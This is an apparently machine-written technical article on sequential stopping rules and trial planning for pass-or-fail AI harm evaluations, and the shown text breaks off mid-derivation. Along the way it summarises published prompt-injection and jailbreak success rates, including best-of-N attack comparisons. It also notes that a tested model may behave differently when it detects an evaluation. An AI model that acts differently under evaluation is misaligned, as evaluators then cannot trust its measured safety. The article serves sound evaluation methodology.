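# Sequential stopping rules and sample-size planning for AI evaluations with imperfect scoring

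## What a stopping rule decides in an evaluation campaign

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics for tests whose length is not fixed in advance. The tester looks at the results as they come in, and a stopping rule set beforehand determines whether to continue. Statisticians developed the method during the Second World War for testing munitions. Medical researchers later adopted it for clinical trials, and in the last few years developers and evaluators have begun to use it on AI systems, where one test run can cost many dollars.

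### A campaign and its two errors

An evaluation campaign runs an AI system many times under a stated test procedure to decide whether it passes. Suppose a company wants to release a customer-service agent that can pay out refunds, but worries that dishonest users will talk it into paying money they are not owed. The evaluator has the agent talk with a simulated fraudster, then labels the outcome harmful if the agent paid out the money and clean if it didn't. One run with one label is a *trial*. *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on the cost of evaluations, also uses the word for a single run of the model. The *scorer* is whatever assigns the label, which could be a rule that searches the payment log, a person who reads the transcript, or a second language model that acts as judge.

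The *true harm rate*, written p, is the share of trials that are really harmful under that procedure. Nobody observes it directly. If 3 of 100 trials give harmful results, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a campaign of that size can easily end without an answer.

The evaluator first has to choose two harm rates that the test must tell apart. The *acceptable rate* p0 is one at which the system should pass, and the *unacceptable rate* p1 is a higher one at which it should fail. If the evaluator chooses p0 = 1% and p1 = 5%, then either verdict is tolerable for a system whose rate lies between them, such as 2% or 3%.

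Chance can still produce the wrong verdict. The *false-fail rate* α is the probability of failing a system whose true harm rate is p0, and the *false-pass rate* β is the probability of passing one whose true harm rate is p1. After a false fail, the developer delays a release to look for a fault that isn't there, while after a false pass, users and others affected by the system bear the harm. Industrial inspectors have long called α the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting deliveries of parts, gives 5% and 10% as the customary values and advises a lower figure for the more serious mistake. In safety testing, that is often the false pass. The running example sets both at 5%.

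Neither rate is the probability that a given verdict is wrong. Suppose a test with both error rates at exactly 5% is applied to 100 systems, 90 good ones with a harm rate of 1% and 10 bad ones with a harm rate of 5%. On average, 4.5 of the good systems and 9.5 of the bad ones fail, so about a third of the systems that fail are good. The same test would give a lower share if more of the systems were bad.

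### The plan with a fixed number of trials

The simplest way to meet the two requirements is to fix the number of trials n in advance and pass the system if at most c of them are harmful. If the trials are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d}\, p^{d} (1-p)^{n-d}$$

*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, expresses this as two equations, in which the sum equals 1 − α at the acceptable rate and β at the unacceptable rate. The equations have no simple direct solution. Because n and c are whole numbers, the evaluator can seldom satisfy both equations exactly, and instead looks for the smallest n that keeps both error rates at or below 5%.

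The search starts with c = 0, a plan that allows no harmful trials. A system with a 5% rate of harmful trials passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. This keeps the false-pass rate below 5%, but an acceptable system with a 1% rate would pass only 55% of the time, so the false-fail rate is 45%. Allowing one harmful trial raises the number of trials needed to 93 and lowers the false-fail rate to 24%. The search keeps increasing c, and n with it, until the false-fail rate is also below 5%.

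| Harmful trials allowed (c) | Fewest trials with a false-pass rate of at most 5% (n) | False-fail rate at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 44.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 124 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 153 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 181 | 3.6% |

The plan is therefore to run 181 trials and pass the system if at most four are harmful. A system with a 1% rate of harmful trials passes with probability 96.4%, and one with a 5% rate passes with probability 4.9%. With 180 trials, the false-pass rate would be 5.07%. No shorter fixed plan works, because if three or fewer harmful trials are allowed, the false-fail rate is already too high at the smallest number of trials that meets the false-pass limit, and extra trials only raise it.

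Between the two design rates, the verdict depends heavily on chance. A system at 2% passes about 70% of the time, and one at 3% passes about 37% of the time. Tightening the false-pass rate to 1%, with everything else unchanged, increases the shortest plan to 259 trials with at most five harmful. Accepting more risk allows a smaller sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan for the same design rates, 1% and 5%, with a 10% risk to the customer, which needs only 134 parts from a lot of 1,000, with at most three defective.

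### Why looking early spoils the test

An evaluator who watches the results of a 181-trial campaign will soon want to stop early, and sometimes stopping doesn't affect the verdict. The system fails at the fifth harmful trial whatever the later results, so the evaluator can stop there. At a harm rate of 5%, this happens after about 100 trials on average. With a good system, the evaluator can save almost no trials this way, because even with no harmful trials so far, a pass is certain only when fewer than five trials remain.

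One shortcut is to run an ordinary significance test as trials accumulate. After n trials, the evaluator calculates the probability that a system with a true harm rate of 1% would produce at least as many harmful results as the tested system has. If that probability is 5% or less, the evaluator declares the harm rate significantly above 1%. Running this test once, at trial 181, is equivalent to the fixed plan and has the same false-fail rate of 3.6%. The evaluator could instead repeat the test after every trial and fail the system at the first significant result.

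A single harmful result within the first five trials is then enough, because a system at 1% produces one there only 4.9% of the time. A second harmful result by trial 35 is also enough, as is a third by trial 82, a fourth by trial 137 or a fifth by trial 181. Each of these deadlines gives bad luck another chance to end the campaign, and the chances accumulate:

| Testing after every trial, up to trial | Acceptable systems failed so far (p = 1%) |
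|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 35 | 8.3% |
| 82 | 10.9% |
| 137 | 12.8% |
| 181 | 13.5% |

The false-fail rate has therefore nearly quadrupled, from 3.6% to 13.5%, although the system, the scorer and the 5% threshold are unchanged. Many of the wrongly failed systems would have passed the full campaign. One harmful result at trial 4 looks alarming, so the evaluator stops, even though the plan allows four in 181 trials.

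Stopping as soon as a pass seems justified causes a similar problem. Suppose the evaluator checks every row of the earlier table and passes the system at the first one it meets, whether that is 59 trials with none harmful, 93 with one, or so on up to 181 with four. Each row used alone holds the false-pass rate to 5%, but using them all gives a system whose true harmful rate is 5% an 11.7% chance of passing.

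Medical statisticians worked out decades ago how repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate in trials that compare two treatments. A false alarm here is a significant difference between identical treatments. For normally distributed measurements tested repeatedly at the 5% level, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the chance of at least one false alarm at 14% after five equally spaced looks, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 100% with unlimited looks. The inflation is milder when outcomes are yes or no, because counts move in whole steps and an exact test's false-alarm rate is usually below its nominal 5%. For such outcomes, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 17% after 50 looks and 23% after 100. Evaluations of harm rates fall into this milder case, but the running example shows that the inflation is still serious.

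Applying a threshold meant for one look at the data to many looks raises the rate of false alarms. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson published a correction that clinicians could read off a small table. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* that ten looks at the 5% level give a false alarm almost 20% of the time, and that a stricter level of 1.07% at each look brings the total back to 5%. McPherson also wanted the number and timing of the looks written into the protocol before the trial began. A stopping rule for an AI evaluation should likewise be fixed in advance, because an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing some of the results can no longer say what its error rates are.

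### From shell inspection to AI agents

Wartime inspectors faced the same temptation to stop early. William Thomas, in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, illustrates the standard procedure with an invented example in which inspectors test 1,000 shells from a lot of 50,000 and destroy the whole lot if five fail to explode. Inspectors felt entitled to stop sooner when a lot was plainly good or bad, and the US Navy asked the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University whether they were right and what the rule should be. The group's director, Allen Wallis, traced the question to a Navy captain, Garret Schyler. In a passage quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Schyler complained that a test of fixed size "may prove wasteful" because a seasoned officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Wallis and the economist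 Milton Friedman worked on the idea, decided it needed a better mathematician, and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. According to Wallis's recollections in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic and suspected that any such test would be less powerful than the existing ones. Two days later he telephoned to say that more powerful sequential tests did exist and that he knew how to construct them. Wald (1945) published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Its central method, the sequential probability ratio test, adds up the evidence after each trial and stops when the sum crosses an upper or a lower boundary. Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* lists earlier and parallel work. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had proposed in 1929 to draw a second sample only when the first was inconclusive,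 and George Barnard was doing related work in Britain during the war.

The method has come back because trials are expensive. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, reading files and calling tools, and the developer pays for every step. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports costs of $0.08 to $32 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. At those prices, the 181 trials of the running example would cost between $14 and about $5,800. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) mentions agent benchmarks in which a single task uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. At $200 a trial, the fixed plan would cost $36,200 for a single verdict on one version of a system. Developers test many versions, a point *EarlyEval* (2026) makes about ordinary software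 benchmarks, where one pass can cost more than $2,200 and a development cycle may involve dozens of passes.

Evaluators have responded by building early-stopping tools. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of scoring models on a large image-and-text leaderboard by 80% by stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points either way. Pilditch's tool, which AISI has released as open-source software, saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in nine test settings. These figures don't carry over to a pass-or-fail campaign, because both come from stopping when an estimate is precise enough. A margin of 2.5 points around an estimate of 3% runs from 0.5% to 5.5%, which includes both rates that the running example has to distinguish. Pilditch's savings are also measured against a generous budget of about 2,000 trials per setting,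 and a plan with fewer trials would leave less to save.

Sequential stopping does not suit every campaign. Armitage pointed out that results must arrive soon enough to guide the decision to continue. An evaluator who launches all 181 trials in parallel, or waits a week for human labels, has spent the money before the stopping rule can save any. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluations cheaper, adds that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule, a condition that matters in practice given the 13.5% above.

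Validity in this sense concerns only chance. The binomial formula behind the 181-trial plan assumes that every label is correct, as do the standard formulas for Wald's test, including those for the expected number of trials. This assumption was mostly safe for shell inspectors, because a shell either explodes or doesn't. A language model that judges transcripts may mistake a polite refusal for compliance, and if it does so at trial 10, it will probably do so again at trial 10,000. More trials then give a more precise estimate of the *observed harm rate* q, the long-run share of trials that the scorer labels harmful, but they don't bring q closer to p. An evaluator can therefore choose p0, p1, α and β carefully, follow the stopping rule exactly, and still test q instead of p. Do the planned error rates and the expected number of trials still hold when the scores are systematically wrong? If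 not, how much must the evaluator know about the scorer to correct them?

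## Choosing what to test and what counts as one trial

### Setting the two harm rates

The answers depend partly on what the evaluator chose to test, starting with the two design rates. The evaluator should base the unacceptable rate, p1, on the damage a release could do. Suppose the refund agent will face 2,000 dishonest users a month and the company loses $50 each time one succeeds. The company would lose $5,000 a month at a harm rate of 5%, and $1,000 at 1%. If it would delay the release to avoid losing $5,000 a month but not $1,000, then 5% and 1% are sensible choices for p1 and p0. The acceptable rate, p0, also has to be achievable. If the best earlier version paid out in 0.8% of trials, a test with p0 = 0.1% and p1 = 0.5% would almost certainly fail that version.

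The gap between the two rates largely determines the cost. With both error rates still at 5%, the shortest fixed plans are:

| Acceptable rate (p0) | Unacceptable rate (p1) | Trials | Harmful trials allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 181 | 4 |
| 1% | 3% | about 520 | 9 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,570 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 1,830 | 4 |

The observed share of harmful trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which must be small compared with the gap. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, so halving the gap should roughly quadruple the number of trials. In the table, each halving only triples it, because lowering p1 towards p0 also makes the results at p1 less variable. The factor approaches four as the gap becomes small relative to the rates. In the last row, the ratio of the two rates is still five to one, but both are a tenth as large, and the campaign needs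 ten times as many trials.

### A harm rate belongs to the whole test

A 5% threshold means little until the evaluator specifies the test that produces the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends both on the model and on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling scheme and the threat model (who attacks, with what access and to what end).

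Results can differ widely between test environments. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. VentureBeat reports that one such attack failed in all 200 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface and extended thinking switched on, it succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts. For a later model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% in a coding environment, which safeguards reduced to 2.09%. Under the running example's thresholds, the same model could pass or fail depending on where the evaluator tested it.

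The scoring rule can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English.

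Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such differences undermine many published comparisons of attack success rates. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They re-examine a comparison that reported 89% success for an attack that varies a model's sampling settings and 31% for an older attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The comparison used the most promising of 392 responses per request for the first attack, but only one response per request for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The paper also finds a different fault in another study, where only one of ten supposedly harmful requests about political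 activities would clearly have broken the provider's policy if the model had complied.

They ask evaluators to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test set represents, what resources and access the attacker has, and how several attempts combine into one result. Evaluators should also check that complying with each test request would be harmful, and report the scorer's accuracy separately for each system and attack. They exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, since one genuine example shows the behaviour is possible, however often it occurs.

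The same problem can arise in a pass-or-fail campaign on a single system, because the campaign compares the system with a threshold. If the evaluator takes a p1 of 5% from a published test with one attempt per request and applies it to a campaign with 20 attempts per request, the comparison has the same fault as comparing 392 responses with one.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the first 59 trials of the refund agent are all clean. With probabilities of 55% at a harm rate of 1% and 4.8% at 5%, this result is about 11 times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unacceptable one, and it multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 11. Kaur uses this ratio to measure the evidence in a null result, meaning n trials with no harm:

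$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}$$

The smaller Λ₀ is, the more strongly the clean result favours the acceptable rate. Kaur reports this strength in bits, where each bit doubles the odds and 59 clean trials give about 3.5 bits. Wald's test adds up the logarithm of the corresponding ratio for each trial, harmful or clean.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be and on the odds before testing. In Kaur's example, releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. The clean result must then shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100, which takes 112 clean trials in the running example.

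The number of trials needed soon becomes impractical for rare harms. Kaur considers an evaluator who wants to know whether a developer has halved a harm rate. If the original rate was 1%, 458 trials with no observed harm shift the odds tenfold in favour of the lower rate. If it was 0.01%, the evaluator needs 46,049 such trials. If it was below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 such trials can't double the odds. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks of such rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and the limit applies only when the attack and scoring rule are fixed and the trials are roughly independent.

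A better attack can provide evidence more cheaply than extra trials. Let e₁ be the probability that one run of the attack succeeds against an unsafe system, and e₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A failed run then provides

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-e_1}{1-e_0}\right| \text{ bits.}$$

If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failure gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is safe. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, five failures together give only 2.92 bits. If the two rates are equal, a failure gives no evidence about whether the system is safe, however high the rates are.

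The same holds for the fixed plans. The evaluator needs only 17 trials with a simulated fraudster who succeeds 20% of the time against acceptable agents and 60% of the time against unacceptable ones, but well over 400 if those rates are 85% and 90%. Both p0 and p1 therefore depend on the attack, so an evaluator who switches to a more skilful fraudster has to set them again.

To weigh a null result, the evaluator must know the attack's success rates against both dangerous and safe systems. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate, e₁, on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. For the refund agent, this could be a copy with its payment checks removed. The rate against safe systems is harder to establish because the evaluator needs a system already known to be acceptable. Either measurement can mislead if the tested model behaves differently when it detects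 an evaluation. The attack may then work well on the control and fail on the target for a reason unrelated to safety.

### Trials that repeat one another

All these calculations count independent trials. If a human expert sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires restarting the procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting each probe as a trial the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. For the refund agent, a conversation of 20 messages is one trial. If the fraudster remembers what worked and refines the story over 20 conversations, all 20 conversations are one trial. Some newer tests let the evaluator choose cases adaptively, but the binomial plan doesn't.

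Trials can also depend on one another even when nobody learns from earlier ones. Suppose the evaluator draws 18 fraud scripts from a large collection and runs each ten times, for 180 trials. In the extreme case, a script either always works or never does, so a harm rate of 5% means that one script in 20 works. A single working script among the 18 produces ten harmful trials, which is enough to fail the system. But the evaluator has a 40% chance of drawing no working script and passing the system, so the false-pass rate is 40%, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. Good systems also fail more often. At a harm rate of 1%, about 17% of them fail, compared with under 4% if the trials were independent.

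Real scripts fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The *intra-cluster correlation* ρ describes where. It is 0 if two runs of the same script are no more alike than runs of different scripts, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs of each script, the *design effect* is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. If the evaluator runs 20 scripts ten times each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 trials are then worth about 54 independent ones, fewer than the 59 needed for even a plan that allows no harmful trials. To match 181 independent trials at the same correlation, the evaluator would need:

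| Runs per script (m) | Design effect | Scripts | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 181 | 181 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 118 | 236 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 80 | 400 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 67 | 670 |

Repeating scripts lets the evaluator write fewer of them, but each extra run adds less information than the last. However often a script runs, it never counts for more than 1/ρ independent trials, or about 3.3 here. The same limit applies when a language model judges one item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten such judgments were worth fewer than two independent ones.

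Correlations in other kinds of language-model tests are often high enough to matter. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention in their answers, ρ was 0.258 with 20 runs per prompt, so 2,400 runs gave only as much information as 407 independent runs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule was around 0.9, and correcting for it widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study measured harm rates, so an evaluator can't assume the same values apply. A small pilot won't give a reliable value either, because at a harm rate of 1% it contains too few harmful trials.

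The safest design draws a new script at random from a large collection for every trial. Each trial then has the same probability p of being harmful, and the binomial formula holds however much the scripts differ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) also found that varying the prompt improved reliability more than repeating it when language models rated how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Five runs of one prompt raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run each of four differently worded prompts raised it to 0.84. An evaluator who has to reuse scripts should at least mix the order of the runs. If all ten runs of the first script come before the second, a sequential test may stop after covering only a few scripts. Kaur also cautions that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends a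 model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial.

Trials that use different scripts can still fail for the same reason. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times as an autonomous hacker against the same practice server. An overload of the provider's service cut short 39 of the Claude Sonnet 4 runs, and an early draft wrongly reported the resulting errors as refusals. In a sequential campaign, a model could pass because of an outage if the scorer labels interrupted trials clean, so the evaluator should decide beforehand which trials are void and how to replace them.

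### One attempt or any of several

An attacker who can try again may care less about how often one attempt succeeds than about whether any of N attempts does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A success rate of 1% per attempt gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a rate of 5% gives 40.1%. An evaluator who counts a ten-attempt campaign as one trial should use these as p0 and p1. The shortest fixed plan then has 20 campaigns and allows at most four successful ones. That is up to 200 attempts, so using fewer trials doesn't reduce the amount of testing. If the evaluator left p0 and p1 at 1% and 5%, the test would be about ten times as strict, because those campaign rates correspond to about 0.1% and 0.5% per attempt.

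The conversion is reliable only if every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose every fraud script works 5% of the time against one agent, while against a second agent, one script in 20 always works and the rest never do. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time against either. With ten attempts using the same script, the success rate rises to 40% against the first agent and stays at 5% against the second.

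Published success rates are also lower than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the success probability vary from request to request according to a beta distribution. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In one of their tests, one attack had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but a higher one by the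 fifteenth. A single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to show how well a system will withstand persistent attackers, so the evaluator should test full campaigns or fit a model like theirs.

Which of the two questions to ask depends on the harm. A company worried about its total refund losses needs the success rate per attempt, because each payout adds to the total. If one success would expose every customer's records, the company needs the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds, where N is the number of tries an attacker could realistically make. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a third question, whether all N attempts succeed, which is useful for measuring how dependable an attack is.

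Reports often don't make clear what counts as one trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so the card supports an estimate of the per-prompt rate but not the per-response rate, even though users receive individual responses.

The running example concerns single attempts, so one trial is one conversation. Each trial uses a randomly drawn script and a simulated fraudster with no memory of earlier conversations.

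## Setting the boundaries and planning the number of trials

### The evidence in one trial

An agent with a harm rate of 5% is five times as likely to produce a harmful conversation as one with a rate of 1%. It is slightly less likely to produce a clean one, with a probability of 0.95 against 0.99, a ratio of 0.96. Wald's test needs only this *likelihood ratio* from each trial. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply, so after n trials with d harmful ones the ratio for the whole campaign is

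$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-d}$$

With d = 0, this is the ratio Kaur uses to measure how much a clean result proves. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a running sum, the *log-likelihood ratio* S. In the running example,

$$S_n = 1.609\,d - 0.0412\,(n-d)$$

Each harmful trial adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 to the sum, and each clean trial adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.0412. A positive sum favours the unacceptable rate, and a negative sum the acceptable one. About 39 clean trials cancel one harmful trial.

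### Where to stop

The test fails the system once the sum reaches an upper boundary, passes it once the sum reaches a lower boundary, and runs another trial otherwise. Wald set the boundaries from the two error rates:

$$\text{fail if } S_n \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{pass if } S_n \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 = 2.944 and −2.944. The test therefore continues until the results are 19 times as likely under one harm rate as under the other.

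These boundaries limit the false-fail and false-pass rates to 1/19 each, or 5.3%. The test stops with a fail only when the sequence of results is at least 19 times as probable at a harm rate of 5% as at 1%. The total probability of failing is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences, so it is also at least 19 times as high at 5% as at 1%. Since no probability exceeds 1, an acceptable system, with a harm rate of 1%, fails at most 1/19 of the time. The same argument applies to false passes, using the sequences that end in a pass.

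In general, write A for (1 − β)/α and B for β/(1 − α), the two boundaries before taking logarithms, and α′ and β′ for the error rates that the test really has. The argument then gives

$$\alpha' \le \frac{1-\beta'}{A}, \qquad \beta' \le B\,(1-\alpha')$$

*Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann* (Lehmann, 2012) combines the two inequalities to show that α′ + β′ can't exceed α + β. In the running example, the two error rates therefore add up to at most 10%, so if one is slightly above 5%, the other must be below 5%. The inequalities would be equalities if the running sum always stopped exactly on a boundary. In practice it usually lands a little beyond the boundary (the *overshoot*), which tends to make the real error rates lower than planned.

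Unlike the threshold of an ordinary significance test, Wald's boundaries already allow for checking the results after every trial. The evaluator can check less often, say after every tenth trial, and the same error limits hold, although the campaign will usually run somewhat longer.

### A rule for counting by hand

The evaluator doesn't need to calculate logarithms during the campaign. For each number of harmful trials, the boundaries translate into two trial numbers:

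| Harmful trials so far | Fail if this count is reached by trial | Pass if the count is still this low at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | never | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |
| 5 | 128 | 272 |
| 6 | 168 | 312 |

Each further harmful trial adds 40 to both numbers. Suppose the refund agent pays out wrongly only in trials 30 and 75. One harmful trial can't fail the agent, and the second comes long after trial 8, too late to fail it. With one harmful result the agent would have passed at trial 112, but with two it can't pass until trial 152. The running sum is 0.41 after trial 30 and 0.21 after trial 75, so by trial 75 the campaign has produced almost no net evidence either way.

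The two boundaries are parallel lines on a graph of harmful trials against total trials. Both rise by one harmful trial every 40 trials, a rate of 2.5%, and the test continues as long as the number of harmful trials after n trials stays within about 1.8 of n/40.

The passing column also shows that being able to stop at any time requires more trials. A fixed plan that allows no harmful trials could pass a system after 59 trials, and one that allows a single harmful trial could pass it after 93. An evaluator who wants both options, and all the later stopping points, needs 72 and 112 trials instead.

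Medical researchers use the same kind of table. gsDesign's *Binomial SPRT*, a guide to software for planning clinical trials, describes a treatment that may cause a serious rash. A rash rate of 4% is acceptable and 10% is not. The design allows a false-fail rate of 4% and a false-pass rate of 20%. The high rash rate is ruled out if none of the first 25 patients has a rash, or only one of the first 40. The rash rate is judged too high if four of the first 14 patients have a rash, or five of the first 29. The formulas above reproduce all four limits. The trial stops at 75 patients, however, and has a fairly high chance of ending without a verdict if the true rash rate is between 4% and 10%.

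gsDesign also points out a shortcut for results that arrive late. If the count crosses the upper boundary even when every missing result is treated as harmless, the alarm stands, because the missing results can only raise the count. An evaluator who runs several conversations at once can fail the refund agent on the same basis while some labels are outstanding. A pass has to wait for all the labels.

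### How many trials to expect

The length of the campaign now depends on the results, so the evaluator can plan only for an average. *Wald's equation* supplies it:

$$E[S_N] = E[N] \times \text{drift}$$

Here N is the number of trials at which the test stops, E is an average over many campaigns, and the *drift* is the average change in the sum per trial. The equation resembles the rule that distance equals time multiplied by speed, but it needs a justification because the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the sum. Whether trial 50 takes place depends only on the first 49 results, so if it does take place, it still changes the sum by the drift on average. Its expected contribution is therefore the drift multiplied by the probability that the campaign gets that far. Adding these probabilities over all trials gives the expected number of trials. The equation would fail if the evaluator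 could look at a result before deciding whether to count it.

At a harm rate p, the drift in the running example is

$$1.609\,p - 0.0412\,(1-p)$$

which is −0.0247 at 1% and +0.0413 at 5%. If the overshoot is ignored, the final sum is either 2.944 or −2.944. An acceptable system passes 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, so its average final sum is

$$0.95 \times (-2.944) + 0.05 \times 2.944 = -2.650$$

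Dividing by the drift gives an expected length of 107 trials. For an unacceptable system, the average final sum is +2.650 and the expected length is 64 trials. Bad systems finish sooner because their sum moves faster. In general, the two expected lengths are

$$E_{p_0}[N] \approx \frac{\alpha \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{p_0 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}}$$

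$$E_{p_1}[N] \approx \frac{(1-\beta) \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + \beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}}$$

At $200 a trial, the sequential test costs about $21,400 on average for an acceptable system and $12,800 for an unacceptable one, compared with $36,200 for the 181 trials of the fixed plan. An evaluator who tests nine acceptable systems for every unacceptable one should expect an average of 103 trials per system. The other pairs of design rates from the previous section give similar savings:

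| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Fixed plan | Expected trials at the acceptable rate | Expected trials at the unacceptable rate | Fewest trials for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 181 | 107 | 64 | 72 |
| 1% | 3% | about 520 | 287 | 201 | 145 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,570 | 850 | 677 | 291 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 1,830 | 1,105 | 653 | 734 |

A budget that covers only the average number of trials is often too small. In the running example, a system with a harm rate of 1% passes at trial 72 in 48.5% of campaigns, at trial 112 in another 23.6% and at trial 152 in another 12.0%. More than one campaign in ten is still undecided after 181 trials. The rule stops eventually with probability 1, but it sets no upper limit on the number of trials, and an evaluator who can pay for only 107 will often run out of money before reaching a verdict.

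The formulas for the expected length also require independent trials with the same harm rate. *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (Zhang, Mei and Cummings, 2022) states this condition separately from the approximations for the error rates. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, the limits on the error rates, unlike the formulas for the expected length, hold without independence. However, the likelihood ratio must account for the dependence. If an evaluator runs each fraud script ten times and still adds 1.609 for every harmful trial, the ratio is wrong and neither the limits nor the formulas hold.

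### Systems between and beyond the two rates

Most systems have a harm rate other than exactly 1% or 5%. To find the chance that such a system passes, Wald's method looks for a number h, other than zero, that satisfies

$$p\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{h} + (1-p)\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{h} = 1$$

The left side is the average factor by which one trial multiplies the quantity e^(hS). Because this factor is 1, the average of e^(hS) stays at its starting value of 1 for the whole campaign. When the test stops, e^(hS) is approximately Bʰ if the system passes and Aʰ if it fails. The chance of passing, L(p), must therefore satisfy L·Bʰ + (1 − L)·Aʰ = 1, which gives

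$$L(p) \approx \frac{A^{h}-1}{A^{h}-B^{h}}$$

Statisticians call this function the *operating characteristic*. At p0, the exponent h is 1 and the formula gives 1 − α. At p1, h is −1 and the formula gives β. When both error rates are 5%, the formula simplifies to 19ʰ/(1 + 19ʰ).

The equation for h has no simple direct solution, but the evaluator can work backwards, as Lehmann suggests, by choosing h and calculating the harm rate that goes with it:

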